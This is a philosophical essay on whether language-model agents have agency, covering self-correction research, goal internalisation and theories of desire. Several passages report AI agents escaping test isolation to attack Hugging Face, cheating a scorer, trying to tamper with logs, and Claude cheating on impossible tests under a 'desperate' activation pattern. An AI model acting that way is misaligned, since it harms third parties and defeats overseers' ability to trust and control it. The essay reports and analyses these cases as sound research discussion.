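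People depend on outside feedback too. Bandura observes that people regulate their conduct more easily when the activity itself shows whether it is going well, as with swimming or balancing a chequebook. So the coding agent's reliance on tests doesn't disqualify it. The agent also planned to run the whole suite again, and an agent that looks for evidence of its own mistakes is doing more than one that waits for the scaffold to deliver it. Spotting a mistake by rereading one's own work, without a test, is harder still.

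### Mistakes the model has to find itself

When a model fails to correct its own mistake, it may not know any better, or it may know better and not use what it knows. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by planting the same mistake in two places. In one condition it was in the user's message. In the other it was at the start of the model's own answer, which the model then continued. The mistakes ranged from "the answer of 1 + 1 is 3" to faulty steps in school mathematics problems and genuine errors from model-written solutions to harder ones. A model that corrects the user but not itself must have had the knowledge. Tsui calls the shortfall a *blind spot* and measures it as

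blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the mistake is the model's / accuracy when it is the user's)

A blind-spot score of 0 means that the model does equally well in both conditions, and 1 means that it never recovers from a mistake in its own answer. Fourteen open models that don't reason before answering averaged 0.645, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.414.

Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake reduced the blind spot in ordinary models by 89 percent on average. Qwen3-32B, with its reasoning switched off, reached the right answer 4.5 percent of the time without the word and 79.3 percent with it. With reasoning switched on, it did so 89.4 percent of the time. Reasoning models in general had little or no blind spot, and several of them, unprompted, most often continued after a planted mistake with words like "Wait".

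Tsui attributes the difference to training data. In most of the collections that developers use to train ordinary models to follow instructions, the typical example contains no words that might mark a correction, such as "wait" or "however". In one collection generated by reasoning models, the typical example contains 170 such words. To test this explanation, Tsui trained a small Llama model on 5,306 examples from another collection generated by reasoning models. The model then solved 55.6 percent of the school problems when the mistake was the user's and 36.3 percent when the mistake was its own. Its blind spot on these problems fell from 0.97 to 0.35.

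The missing word is only part of the cause. Tsui measured how the activations of two small models differed between the two conditions, then removed that difference while the models processed mistakes in their own answers. The models corrected themselves more often, while random changes of the same size mostly didn't have this effect. Adding "Wait" hardly changed the activations in this respect, so it seems to work through a separate mechanism.

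The experiment can't separate the effect of whose mistake it was from the effect of where it appeared, because the user's mistakes came before the model began its reply and the model's own came partway through it. Tsui therefore makes claims only about the model's role in the conversation, not about authorship. The planted mistakes also exaggerate the practical problem. When Tsui took mistakes that models had actually made and left uncorrected, and presented them as the user's, the models caught between 4.3 and 10.8 percent. They may have lacked the knowledge to recognize the rest.

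Every problem in the benchmark contains a mistake, so a model that doubted everything it wrote could do well. Huang and colleagues' models went wrong by doubting correct answers. A better test would include correct answers and count how many the model changes to wrong ones after "Wait".

Tsui also limited the answers to 1,024 tokens, whereas a real repair can go on for hours. The evidence about longer work is less encouraging. Most of the newer models in Menon and colleagues' simulated fund failed to recover consistently from an inherited record of bad trading, and the Claude Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues studied grew more confident during repairs that eventually failed. Nothing as clear as a failed test interrupted the agent in either study. If the coding agent had no tests for discounts, its ability to correct a failed edit would be weak evidence that it would ever find the fault.

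### What remains after the run

Suppose a similar fault turns up in the shop's code a week later. The scaffold starts a new record, so the agent may well first blame the rounding again. Psychologists usually define learning as a lasting change caused by experience, and by that definition the agent learned nothing. AI researchers use the word more loosely. Van Duijn and colleagues describe a shift in emphasis from learning during training to learning while the model is in use. In their sense, the agent did learn that rounding wasn't the cause, but only while the record was part of its input.

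This is enough for self-reactiveness. A waiter who notices that he has brought the wrong soup and exchanges it has corrected his conduct, even if he has forgotten it by morning. But Bandura also expects that people who observe themselves over time will begin to notice patterns, which they can test by deliberately changing something. The smoker might notice that he smokes most after talking to his brother, and let his brother's calls go to voicemail for a week to see whether he smokes less. He has to compare many occasions to do this, and the record of a single run contains only one.

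Engineers can make an agent's experience last by storing notes or by training the model further. These methods resemble two kinds of human memory, one of which can survive brain damage that impairs the other. Henry Molaison could form hardly any new conscious memories after brain surgery. When the psychologist Brenda Milner had him trace a star while watching his hand in a mirror, he improved over three days without remembering that he had done it before. Similarly, training a model on its past runs can improve its performance without leaving it a record of them. Stored notes give an agent that record, but they don't train the model that reads them.

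In Reflexion, the agent writes notes of this kind itself, as comments. Such notes can also do harm. The note "Rounding is not the cause of wrong totals" was true of one fault in one shop, but an agent that treated it as a general rule would overlook the next real rounding error.

Training can produce broader changes. Over 98 percent of Tsui's 5,306 examples had nothing to do with mathematics, yet the model became better at correcting mistakes in mathematics. But it didn't learn this from its own conduct, because the examples came from other models and Tsui selected them. Reinforcement learning comes closer to learning from one's own conduct, because developers let the model attempt problems and adjust it to favour the attempts that succeeded, though they also decide what counts as success.

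Human standards come from other people too, through their reactions, teaching and example. Bandura adds that people construct their own standards by reflecting on what they have taken from many sources, rather than absorbing them ready-made. An agent with notes on fifty repairs could do a modest version of this. It might find that its first diagnosis had been wrong for most of the pricing faults, adopt a rule of comparing orders before it edits anything, and drop the rule if the next ten repairs took just as long. This would be much more like the learning Bandura describes, as long as the standing instructions hadn't told it to take each step.

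## Whether goals given by people can be the agent's own

If the coding agent adopted its own rule of comparing orders before it edits anything, it would still follow that rule in order to repair the shop, and it would repair the shop because a programmer had asked. Some critics think this rules out agency. Their argument, as reconstructed here, uses *end* to mean a goal that doesn't serve a further goal.

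1. Only something that originates its own ends has agency.
2. The ends of a language-model agent come from people.
3. So a language-model agent has no agency. It is an instrument, however cleverly it chooses its means.

A critic can grant that the agent sets subgoals, anticipates results, checks its work and changes its strategy, but still deny that performing Bandura's functions is enough for agency. Bandura defines agency as requiring intentional influence, without specifying where the intention comes from.

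The "people" in premise 2 include the programmer who types the request, the person who wrote the scaffold's standing instructions, and the developers who trained the model. These people may want different things.

### Three versions of the objection

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the philosopher Elena Popa imagines software that monitors a patient's mental health. When the signs are ambiguous, it overestimates the risk of self-harm and advises the patient to get help. Nobody programmed that specific advice, and the software may have learned for itself which signs to treat as warnings. But its caution makes sense only given the aim of encouraging people to seek help, which its designers chose. Popa accepts that a system may set its own goals, but she counts them as subgoals of what its designers built it to do.

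Popa grants such systems "minimal agency" rather than treating them as mere instruments. Minimal agency requires only that a system be distinct from its surroundings and do something by itself according to a goal or norm, which can be someone else's. Only more advanced agents, such as human adults, pursue their own goals. Popa's main concern is responsibility. If a toy robot learns to race around a flat and injures a child, she traces the responsibility to its design, even though nobody foresaw the behaviour. Even if she is right, the robot can still be an agent, since a company can be liable for what its delivery drivers do, and the drivers are agents.

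In *AI systems do not (yet) have purposes of their own*, Nicholas Shea (2026) agrees that AI agents, unlike rocks and glaciers, act for purposes, but holds that these purposes are imposed from outside, even when a system pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want from it. He thinks that only living things have purposes of their own so far, but that AI systems could develop them, and he sees "tiny hints" of this already. Gaurav Suri and Jay McClelland take a similar position in their book *The Emergent Mind*. According to Science and Culture Today's *Is Anyone Home in the Machine?* (2026), they write that current systems "generally lack goal systems of their own", and Suri thinks engineers could someday build them. On these views, premise 2 describes present technology and could become false.

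The third version accepts the argument and its conclusion. A 2026 article in Social Europe defines agency as the capacity to originate one's own goals, and proposes testing for it by asking whether the system can refuse a task because of its own values or interests. The article applies this test to an incident in which AI agents did something nobody had asked for.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated during a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), from the research nonprofit METR, the attack lasted several days and the agents coordinated it on an unsanctioned message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and 688 of them took part in the attack, according to Newsbeast's Greek news report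 *Πράκτορες τεχνητής νοημοσύνης της OpenAI συντονίστηκαν μόνοι τους*.

Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary with the same title as the report that within four hours the agents had found a way to cheat on the entire test. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept the cheated answers, and tried to tamper with the logs. About 30 to 40 percent of the tasks were impossible to solve as instructed. The agents expected a scorer that would check how they had reached their answers, but no such scorer existed, and Social Europe reports that the cheated answers would have received full marks.

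That article describes this as obedience, because the agents never questioned an absurd assignment and broke out of their isolation only to complete it. It argues that real agents would probably have refused, or would have broken out "in order to be free". The remark about freedom is weak, because a contented monk doesn't want to leave the monastery but is still an agent. The claim that the agents were serving an assigned goal is more plausible, since everything they did began with the test.

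But "obedience" doesn't describe this behavior well, because the agents had instructions about how to solve the tasks and tried to hide that they hadn't followed them. A student who breaks into the school office to change her exam record wants the mark that the school told her to aim for, but she isn't obeying the school. Nobody had told the agents to get a good score by any means. That goal more likely came from training, in which developers reward a model for scoring well, and Social Europe reports that earlier training had reinforced the hacking and the coordination. If so, people caused the goal without choosing it. Premise 2 is still true in the sense that the agents' ends had human causes, but it can't mean that people always decide what those ends are.

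Some agents also gave up their own runs to help the others. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes one that wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning. It tried to delay, then apparently agreed to an experiment that would make it fail individually. If its assigned goal was to pass its own test, it abandoned that goal. The Social Europe author replies that developers had trained these models to help one another, and that "sacrifice" is just the humanlike language they use. This may well be right, but if a trained tendency overrode the assignment, that undermines the same author's claim that the agents remained wholly focused on the goals people had defined for them.

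The sacrifice may also have been small, since an agent that expects to fail anyway loses little by failing for the group. A reader in an online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* notes that the recruiting agents appealed to others that had nearly used up their budgets or were "poisoned", meaning that they expected to be marked down whatever they did.

### The agents that refused

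Many agents acknowledged that the attack was outside the scope of their test and took part anyway, with very few exceptions, according to Newsbeast. METR's report quotes one of the exceptions. After working out what another agent was probably doing, it concluded, "This is malicious activity, I should avoid it." A second agent vetoed a plan to deceive people, as a reader points out in the same online discussion, although it had played a large part in the attack up to then. (Roughly 500 agents used the message board without joining the attack, but that doesn't make them refusers. Some may never have had the opportunity.)

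These refusals look like evidence of agency by the test the Social Europe article proposes. The article replies that the same models refused in some runs and joined in others, which suggests random variation rather than a position held on principle. Chance could explain the difference, because a language model's output is partly random, but the runs also differed in what the agents had read and done before they decided. We can't tell whether the agents acted on principle until we know what those differences were.

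An experimenter could find out by restarting one run many times from just before the decision. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the agent refuses in 10 runs out of 100. When she adds a message saying that the attack would expose the private files of Hugging Face's customers, it refuses in 60. With an irrelevant message of the same length, it refuses in 11. The outcome of any single run would still be a matter of chance, but the refusal rate would clearly depend on a reason. If all three figures were around 10, the author would be right.

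The investigators could not have done this with the model behind most of the activity, because OpenAI had deactivated it. It is also hard to say how common refusal was. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that OpenAI limited the investigation to one week of the agents' activity. The investigators relied on AI models to read the records, and METR's chief scientist, Hjalmar Wijk, called that analysis "very credulous" about the agents' reasoning.

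Even a clear experimental result might not satisfy the author. Developers train models to refuse to help with attacks, so the values behind a refusal come from people just as much as the goal behind the attack does. If having values that come from people disqualifies the refusals, no trained system can pass the test, whatever it does, and the test adds nothing to premise 2. If it doesn't, a few of the agents may have passed.

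The author also argues that the ability to refuse is what matters. A person who carries out an absurd order has to overcome something in herself, such as her judgement or discomfort. These systems, the author claims, have no ends that an assigned goal could conflict with. That claim about the systems is wrong as a description of behaviour, because appeals to trained values such as honesty could draw agents in the simulated investment fund away from their assigned goal, though that doesn't mean the agents felt any discomfort.

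### Working towards someone else's goal

Most people spend their working days on goals that somebody else chose, and they are still considered agents. Psychologists have studied how much a goal's origin matters. In the 1980s, Gary Latham repeatedly found that people performed as well with assigned goals as with goals they had helped set, while Miriam Erez found that they performed worse with assigned goals. In 1988 the two published four experiments they had designed together to settle the dispute, with Edwin Locke as mediator.

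The disagreement turned out to come mainly from the instructions. Erez had told people their goal in a few words, while Latham had also given them a reason for it. People who were assigned a goal with a reason did about as well as those who had helped set theirs, but people who were given the goal as a curt order did worse.

This is evidence against premise 1, since people who plan and work towards an experimenter's target are exercising agency by any psychologist's standard. But the critic can plausibly reply that the volunteers already had ends of their own, perhaps earning course credit or being helpful, and accepted the target because it served those ends. That would also explain why giving a reason helped, since a reason motivates only someone who already cares about something. So the experiments refute the claim that an agent must originate *every* goal it pursues, but they leave open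 whether it must originate the ends that those goals serve.

### Where human ends come from

The smoker wants to quit so that he will live to see his daughter's children grow up. He didn't choose to care about his daughter. Evolution made parents likely to love their children, and his own parents showed him how a father behaves. Nobody can have chosen all of their values, because they would have needed some values to choose by. If an agent originates an end only when the end has no source outside the agent, premise 1 implies that no human has agency. This reply succeeds, so the critic has to mean something weaker by "originate".

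A person's goal can be their own even if someone else intended them to have it. This weakens one way of distinguishing AI from living things, which is that designers have intentions and evolution doesn't. Popa contrasts the goals of living things, which come from nature and nurture, with those of AI, which designers set through programming and training. But nurture includes other people's intentions too. Adam Nash was born in Colorado in 2000 after his parents selected an embryo whose tissue matched his sister's, partly so that blood from his umbilical cord could treat her inherited anaemia. His parents had a purpose in having him, but that didn't make treating anaemia his own goal in life. Parents can also succeed in giving a child a goal. If a baker brings up her son to take over the bakery, and he comes to love the work, the ambition is his even though she planned it.

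Popa's hardest case is artificial organisms that reproduce. She argues that their reproduction would serve the research project, for instance by saving the scientists from making each generation from scratch. That explains why the scientists built them to reproduce, but like the Nashes' reasons for having Adam, it doesn't settle what goals the organisms themselves would have.

The critic's better argument is that the baker's son can get bored with bread and leave. In the investment fund, editing one sentence changed some models' goal, and hardly any upbringing gives parents that much control. So perhaps an agent can get its ends from others, but must be able to examine them, make them its own and sometimes give them up. This version of premise 1 is much better, and it makes premise 2 nearly irrelevant, because an end that came from people could meet the new condition.

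### Puppets and language agents

Calling something an instrument suggests that somebody else controls it. *Do Language Agents Have Wellbeing?*, a set of teaching slides from Sorbonne Université, presents a test for this from the philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini. Under their test, something has mental states only if nobody else's beliefs and desires about its behaviour explain everything it does. A marionette fails: it raises its arm because the puppeteer wants the arm up and believes that pulling a string will raise it. Fictional characters fail because of their authors, and Microsoft because of its employees.

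Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents pass this test. When the coding agent compared the orders that failed with those that succeeded, the programmer had no beliefs about discount codes and may have been away. The Hugging Face agents are a clearer case, because nobody realised what they were doing for two months.

The puppet condition challenges the step from "has no ends of its own" to "is an instrument", but neither premise. Premise 2 is about where an agent's ends come from, while the condition is about what explains its individual actions. The condition shows that a language agent isn't an instrument in the way a puppet is, but it can't show that the agent has ends of its own. A river also meets the condition, because nobody's beliefs explain its course. This isn't a fault in Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's argument, because they need only a necessary condition to stop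 their theory from attributing minds to puppets and characters in novels.

The slides also describe a stricter criterion from the philosopher Patrick Butlin, which excludes the river. Butlin counts something as an agent if its outputs can be explained by its sensitivity to *instrumental value*. Such a system changes in response to information about its goals, in a way that makes it more likely to achieve them over several steps. This excludes systems that succeed only because their designers already knew what to do, but it clearly includes Reflexion, in which an agent comments on its failed attempts before trying again. The criterion concerns how a system learns to choose its means, so a system with assigned goals can meet it, and anyone who accepts it has to reject premise 1. Butlin does see a gap in many such agents, which don't reflect on their goals. In one well-known experiment, language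 agents playing the inhabitants of a small town periodically drew general conclusions from their memories, but they never reflected in this way on their goals, which stayed as the designers had written them.

### Making a goal one's own

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan have studied how people come to hold goals that began as someone else's. They call this process *internalisation* and distinguish four main stages. The smoker can illustrate these stages if we suppose he is quitting because his daughter asked.

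- *External regulation*: he quits because she won't bring the children to a house that smells of smoke. If she stopped checking, he would start again.
- *Introjection*: he quits because he would be ashamed to face her. The pressure now comes from himself, but he still experiences it as pressure.
- *Identification*: he has come to think that his health is worth the trouble.
- *Integration*: not smoking also fits with the other things he cares about, such as hill walking and being around for the grandchildren.

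People don't have to pass through these stages in order, and many goals never get beyond the first or second. But the daughter is the source of the goal in all four stages, and by the last it is his own in every sense that matters to him. If Deci and Ryan are right, a goal's origin doesn't determine whose goal it is, so premise 1 is false for human beings. Whether the same holds for language-model agents depends on whether anything similar happens in them.

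Deci and three colleagues tested internalisation in 1994 with a deliberately dull task, pressing a key whenever a dot of light appeared on a screen. The experimenters varied whether they gave each student a reason for doing the task, admitted that it was boring, and avoided words like "must". Then they left each student alone for a few minutes with the computer and other things to do. Students who had received more of these supports spent more time on the task when nobody required it. Among those who had received at least two, students who kept going longer also tended to report that they had felt free and found the task useful. Among those who had received fewer, the relationship was reversed, which suggests that the students who kept going did so because they felt they ought to.

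The programmer's request to the coding agent is like external regulation, since the scaffold repeats it in every input. Aims that come from training are better candidates for being the agent's own, because nobody has to restate them and they can make a model refuse what a user asks. But introjected rules are internal too, whereas an integrated goal also fits with the person's other goals. The Hugging Face agents showed little of this integration. Most of those that recognised the attack as out of bounds joined in, and one helped with the attack but then refused to deceive people. People are often just as inconsistent, but we don't usually describe the principles they break this easily as fully their own.

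The 1994 experiment could be adapted for the coding agent. In half the runs, the programmer would only tell it to make the tests pass. In the other half, she would add that the shop is overcharging customers. Once the tests passed, the scaffold would remove her request, leave any reason she gave in the record, and show a message that the agent could stop or do whatever it liked. The experimenter would count how often the agent went on to look for other invoices that overcharged customers.

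If the agent corrected invoices more often when it had been given the reason, the mention of customers might only have made invoices a more likely topic. To check for this, the record in some of those runs should also include a note that the shop closed last month and has refunded everyone. An agent that had adopted the aim of sparing customers would then have nothing left to do in the shop's code. If the agent still corrected invoices just as often, it would only be continuing the kind of work already in the record.

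## Whether agency requires wanting, needs or a living body

A person who learned that the shop had closed and refunded everyone would see no point in correcting its invoices and would stop. Seeing a point in something involves caring how it turns out. Bandura's theory includes this kind of caring, since he argues that people regulate themselves partly through satisfaction when they meet a standard and dissatisfaction when they fall short. The coding agent compares results with a standard and makes corrections, so it has at least the outline of self-reactiveness. Whether it has more than that depends on what dissatisfaction does in self-regulation.

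Bandura and Cervone gave people a strenuous task and asked how dissatisfied they were with their performance. Among those who had both a goal and feedback, the people who then increased their effort most were dissatisfied but confident that they could reach the goal. Knowing the size of a gap doesn't determine how hard someone will work to close it, so a smoker could count his cigarettes accurately and still keep the packet.

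Brain injuries can take away a person's drive to act but leave the ability. In the 1980s the French neurologist Dominique Laplane and his colleagues described patients with damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain, who would sit for hours doing nothing without getting bored. Yet they could carry out demanding tasks when somebody told them to. The coding agent is similar in that it does nothing until it receives a request. If one of these patients plans a route at his doctor's request and corrects a wrong turn, he is surely acting intentionally, so an action can count as agency without a strong feeling behind it. But these patients had wanted things for decades before their injuries, and they may have kept some preferences, so their cases don't show whether a being that had never wanted anything could be an agent.

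### Patterns that correspond to emotions

A model might have an internal state that functions like dissatisfaction but doesn't show in its text. Asking the model is a poor way to find out. In 2025 Ziv Ben-Zion and colleagues gave GPT-4 a standard anxiety questionnaire, scored from 20 to 80. Its score rose from about 31 to about 68 after it read accounts of traumatic events, then fell to about 44 after relaxation exercises. A program that merely continued a frightening story in a suitable tone would give much the same answers.

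Anthropic researchers published better evidence in April 2026. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about characters feeling particular emotions, and identified a pattern in its activations for each emotion. They then gave the model programming tasks with tests that no legitimate solution could pass. The "desperate" pattern grew stronger as the model's attempts failed. When the researchers artificially strengthened this pattern, the model cheated more often, writing code that passed the tests without solving the problem. Strengthening the "calm" pattern made it cheat less often. Sometimes the model cheated more even though its text stayed composed.

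The same team had the model choose between activities. Strengthening a pattern for a positive emotion while the model read about an option made the model more likely to prefer that option.

So a state that responds to failure can change what an agent does next, which is part of what dissatisfaction does in people. In this case it pushed the model towards lowering its standard, whereas Bandura would expect moderate dissatisfaction to produce more effort. He also expected strong dissatisfaction to interfere with good problem-solving, and desperation is a strong state. The researchers don't claim that the model feels anything. They also found that these patterns mostly track whichever emotion matters for the text the model is currently producing, including the emotions of fictional characters. Such patterns needn't indicate a lasting mood, just as a novelist can draw on her knowledge of despair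 to write a chapter and be cheerful soon afterwards.

Self-reproach depends on feeling responsible, so an experimenter could look for something closer to it by varying whether the coding agent is to blame for a failure. In one run, the agent's own edit would break a test. In another, the same test would fail because a server is down. If the "desperate" pattern is just as strong in both runs, it is probably a response to bad news in general. If it is much stronger after the agent's own mistake, it would at least resemble a reaction to one's own conduct.

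### Radioman

Patrick Butlin thinks many language agents meet his criterion of agency, sensitivity to instrumental value, but probably don't want anything. He argued in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022) that the criterion separates two kinds of machine learning. A program trained on labelled photographs learns to label each photograph more accurately, but its answers don't affect which one it sees next. A program trained by reinforcement learning to play chess can learn to sacrifice a knight for the position this leads to ten moves later.

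It isn't obvious where language agents fall, since, as Butlin's abstract on PhilPeople points out, they select their outputs by querying a language model. The Sorbonne Université slides give his verdicts on four cases:

- *A chatbot without further training* is a borderline case. It depends on whether the model learns systematically from the text in front of it.
- *A chatbot trained on human ratings* qualifies, with the reservation that its training rewards single replies and not whole conversations.
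- *The inhabitants of Smallville*, the simulated town in which agents reflect on their memories, qualify because their memories, reflections and lists of goals let them learn what works.
- *Reflexion agents*, which comment on their failed attempts, qualify most clearly.

The coding agent would qualify too, because it used the result of one repair to choose the next. Developers now also reward models for completing whole tasks, which removes the reservation about ratings. The agent might even act for reasons. Butlin (2023), in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, argued that a system can do this if it uses a model of its environment to search ahead. For the coding agent, this depends on whether its forecasts guide its edits, which nobody has tested.

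Butlin's doubts about desire come from a thought experiment by the philosopher Warren Quinn, published in 1993. Radioman is disposed to turn on any radio he sees that is off, though he sees nothing good in doing so, not even hearing music or the news. The disposition combines with his beliefs in the way a desire would, so if he believes there is a silent radio in the kitchen, he goes there. Yet most people find it hard to say that he has any reason to turn it on. Butlin concludes that combining with beliefs to guide action isn't enough to make a state a desire. Radioman's disposition is unconnected to anything else he cares about, and the same may be true of the coding agent's pursuit of passing tests.

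He proposes two further conditions. One is that the process that selects actions must be practical reasoning, which is judged by whether the actions serve the goal. Predicting text has a different standard of success, since a terrible repair can be an excellent prediction if the model is continuing a story about a hopeless programmer. Whether a model trained to predict text has also learned practical reasoning is an empirical question, and training that rewards working repairs makes it more likely that it has.

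The other condition concerns how desires come about and change. Frustration makes people revise desires that clash. A woman who wants to run a marathon and also to go out every night, for example, will be tired and cross until one of the desires weakens. Doing something can also strengthen or weaken the wish to do it again, and people endorse some of their desires on reflection and suppress others. These processes tend to make a person's desires fit together. The Smallville agents had fixed goals and none of these processes, and nothing in the invoice run could have made the coding agent want passing tests less.

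This is too strong as a requirement about how a desire originates. In 1994 lightning struck an American surgeon, Tony Cicoria. Some weeks later he developed a craving for piano music and taught himself to play. He clearly wanted to play, even though the lightning didn't produce that desire by fitting it in with his old ones. He differs from Radioman because he loved the music and rearranged his life around it. Butlin could accept this, since his condition also covers how desires change after they appear. But then a goal's connections to an agent's other concerns are what matter, and a model could have such connections without acquiring them as people do.

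Radioman also shows which item on Bandura's list depends on wanting. He can plan a trip to the kitchen, foresee that the radio will come on, and try another switch if it doesn't. He would have trouble with self-reflectiveness, which includes examining one's own aims, because he would find no reason to pursue this one. An agent without desires could therefore do much of what Bandura describes, but it would have no basis for judging whether its aims were worth pursuing.

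### What the leading theories of desire require

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *AI Wellbeing*, think that existing language agents probably have desires. They consider what each of the leading theories of desire implies, rather than defending one. Their main example is a Smallville agent whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. It met and invited every resident of the town, asked what activities they would like, and included their suggestions in the plan.

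On a *dispositional* theory, to want something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. The Smallville agent's invitations to a party fit this description. *Interpretationists* such as Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett hold that a being has the desires that make the best sense of its behaviour, and the agent's conversations would seem unconnected without a desire to hold the party. *Representationalists* require an internal state that has a meaning and causes behaviour roughly as common sense expects a desire to. The Smallville agents have memory files containing sentences that affect what they do. David Lewis's version of functionalism identifies a desire with whatever plays the role described in everyday sayings about desires, and the designers built the files to play that role.

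Under some theories, language agents may lack desires or full beliefs. If wanting something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, an agent that can't feel pleasure wants nothing. Eric Schwitzgebel's account of belief includes dispositions to conscious experience, so an agent without experience could be at most a borderline believer. If a desire must play the role that psychology discovers it plays in human beings, a language agent may be built too differently to have desires.

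The problem with this survey is that Radioman also has a desire on several of the theories that favour the agents, and his case was the reason for doubting that such theories are complete. Philosophers developed these theories mainly for people and animals, who usually care about what they pursue, so there was little need to say whether the pursuing or the caring makes something a desire.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini address compulsion using Chris Heathwood's distinction between being disposed to get something and being genuinely attracted to it. They suggest that an agent is genuinely attracted to an action when it arrives at the action by reasoning about how to achieve its basic goals. A drug that takes over someone's motives bypasses this reasoning. But if a radio is on a high shelf, Radioman can work out that he needs a ladder, and this reasoning doesn't make radios any more attractive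 to him. The suggestion explains why an agent attracted to a goal is also attracted to the means, but not what makes the goal attractive.

The case that language models have beliefs is stronger. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that language models satisfy key conditions from several theories of representation, drawing on research into the models' internal workings. This would help show that a model has information about the world, but something can have such information without wanting anything, as a street map does.

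### Needs

Unlike a language model, Radioman gets hungry. Enactivists think this difference matters more than anything about radios, because they trace mind and agency to the activity by which living things maintain themselves. On their view, something that needs nothing has nothing at stake, so its actions can't succeed or fail from its own standpoint. In *Transforming Agency*, Barandiaran and Almendros (2024) apply this argument to language models. They derive three conditions for agency from an earlier definition of an agent as a system "doing something by itself according to some goals or norms".

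- *Individuality*: the system produces itself, or at least keeps itself going, and in doing so marks itself off from its surroundings.
- *Normativity*: its standards come from this activity. What keeps the system going is good for it, and what breaks it down is bad.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system itself adjusts its dealings with its surroundings according to those standards, so it is the source of what it does.

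A bacterium swimming towards sugar meets all three conditions. Its metabolism makes the molecules that keep the metabolism running, along with a membrane that separates the cell from the water. Sugar is therefore good for it and some chemicals are poison, whatever anyone thinks. The bacterium also does the swimming itself. When a nurse turns a hospital patient over in bed, the patient is better off by his own standards, but being turned over isn't his action.

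Barandiaran and Almendros add a psychological level to their account because metabolic standards alone could explain eating but not writing a philosophy paper. Practice sustains habits, and a person is partly a network of habits that support one another. Someone who thinks of herself as a philosopher struggles to get a sentence right because that identity gives her standards to meet.

Language models largely fail to meet these conditions. People build a model, supply its electricity and keep it running, and nothing it computes helps to produce or repair it. It is also unclear which part of the system would be the individual. The model faces no risk of falling apart that its actions could reduce, and its developers chose the error measure used to train it. Barandiaran and Almendros grant that it has some interactional asymmetry. A prompt starts it, but when a scaffold feeds its outputs back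 to it, the model partly determines what it will respond to next. Cuffari, Pérez-Verdugo and Barandiaran (2026) reach the same conclusion about newer systems in *Incorporating Machine-Others*. They call a model's text *purpose-structured* because the model learned from writing by people who had purposes, but they don't consider the model itself *purposeful*.

Reasoning models now often correct mistakes planted in their own answers without being prompted, so one piece of evidence in *Transforming Agency* is out of date. The paper says that models never realise they have made a mistake unless somebody prompts them, and treats this as a sign that they lack standards of their own. The newer finding doesn't weaken the argument much, because a program can detect an error by a standard that it has no stake in. No improvement in performance could satisfy the individuality condition, because that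 condition concerns how a system exists.

Functionalists reject the enactivist conditions because they think it shouldn't matter whether something that has a mental state also repairs its own membrane. Barandiaran and Almendros acknowledge that someone who starts from a computational theory of mind can comfortably call language models agents, but they reply that too many things count as actions under such a theory. Functionalists can object in turn that the enactivist standard excludes systems that plan and correct themselves but includes bacteria, which Bandura would not have called agents.

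Cases in which people act against their own survival help test whether agency depends on bodily needs. In 1981 Bobby Sands, an Irish republican prisoner, died after 66 days on hunger strike. Refusing food was bad for him by the standard of his body's needs, but it was fully deliberate. An enactivist can reasonably reply that he was maintaining his identity as a republican, but then his body's needs didn't set the standard he acted on. A language-model agent could then, in principle, have standards of its own if it had a pattern of conduct that sustained itself. Suppose a coding agent's notes shape how it makes repairs, and each repair strengthens or revises the notes. That would be something like a single habit, though a person has thousands of habits that affect one another.

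Engineers could also build an agent that pays for its own computing by repairing code for shops, and stops running when its account is empty. Its mistakes would then threaten its continued operation. An enactivist might object that this need is artificial, since somebody could restart the agent from a stored copy, whereas nobody can revive a starved bacterium. The possibility of a restart does make failure less serious. It is less clear why it should remove agency, because a woman who knew that doctors could restore her from a copy would still be acting when she crossed the road.

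The enactivists and the engineers have some common ground in reinforcement learning. Rafiee and Sutton (2026), in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence*, want AI researchers to adopt enactive ideas, and they split normativity into two questions: whether a system evaluates its own behaviour, and whether its criteria of success come from itself. They answer no to both for language models, which in their view learn by imitating human writing and depend on outside signals for evaluation. They think reinforcement learning comes closer, because the agent acts, gets feedback and evaluates what happens from its own position. They are careful to call this a resemblance and not an equivalence, and say that key elements are still missing or weak. (Richard Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, so he isn't a neutral judge of its merits.)

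Their verdict on language models is too sweeping about self-evaluation. Developers train many current models by reinforcement learning as well as by imitation, and the evidence on confidence shows that models can tell their right answers from their wrong ones somewhat better than chance. The verdict is better supported on where the criteria for self-evaluation come from, since developers decide what earns a reward. But that is again a question about the origin of goals, and people get many of their standards from others too.

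### Experience

Some philosophers would say that the only thing that matters is whether there is a conscious subject to do the wanting. John Searle held that only a being capable of conscious thought can have thoughts with genuine content. On his view, an unconscious program has no intentions, however well it plans. Barandiaran and Almendros also appeal to experience when they explain action. They contrast the sense of direction a person has in reaching for a bicycle with what happens when the wind pushes her towards it.

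Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject Searle's view that desire requires consciousness. They argue that if aliens landed and began to negotiate, we could know that the aliens had beliefs and desires while still wondering whether they were conscious. Experience also plays no part in most theories of belief and desire. The alien case shows that evidence of desires needn't settle whether a being is conscious, but it doesn't quite show that desires can exist without consciousness. Someone who agrees with Searle can say that the successful negotiation is itself a sign that the aliens are conscious.

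*AI Wellbeing* has a better argument, although it is about wellbeing rather than agency. Suppose a being behaves exactly like a person but experiences nothing, and getting what it wants does it no good. If it then gained a single unchanging experience, of a blank white field, it would be conscious, but it is hard to believe that getting what it wants would become good for it. Similarly, if the being's plans weren't intentions before, experiencing a white field wouldn't make them intentions. So anyone who thinks agency needs experience should say which experience it needs and how that experience is connected to the plan. Feeling dissatisfied with one's own work is a plausible candidate.

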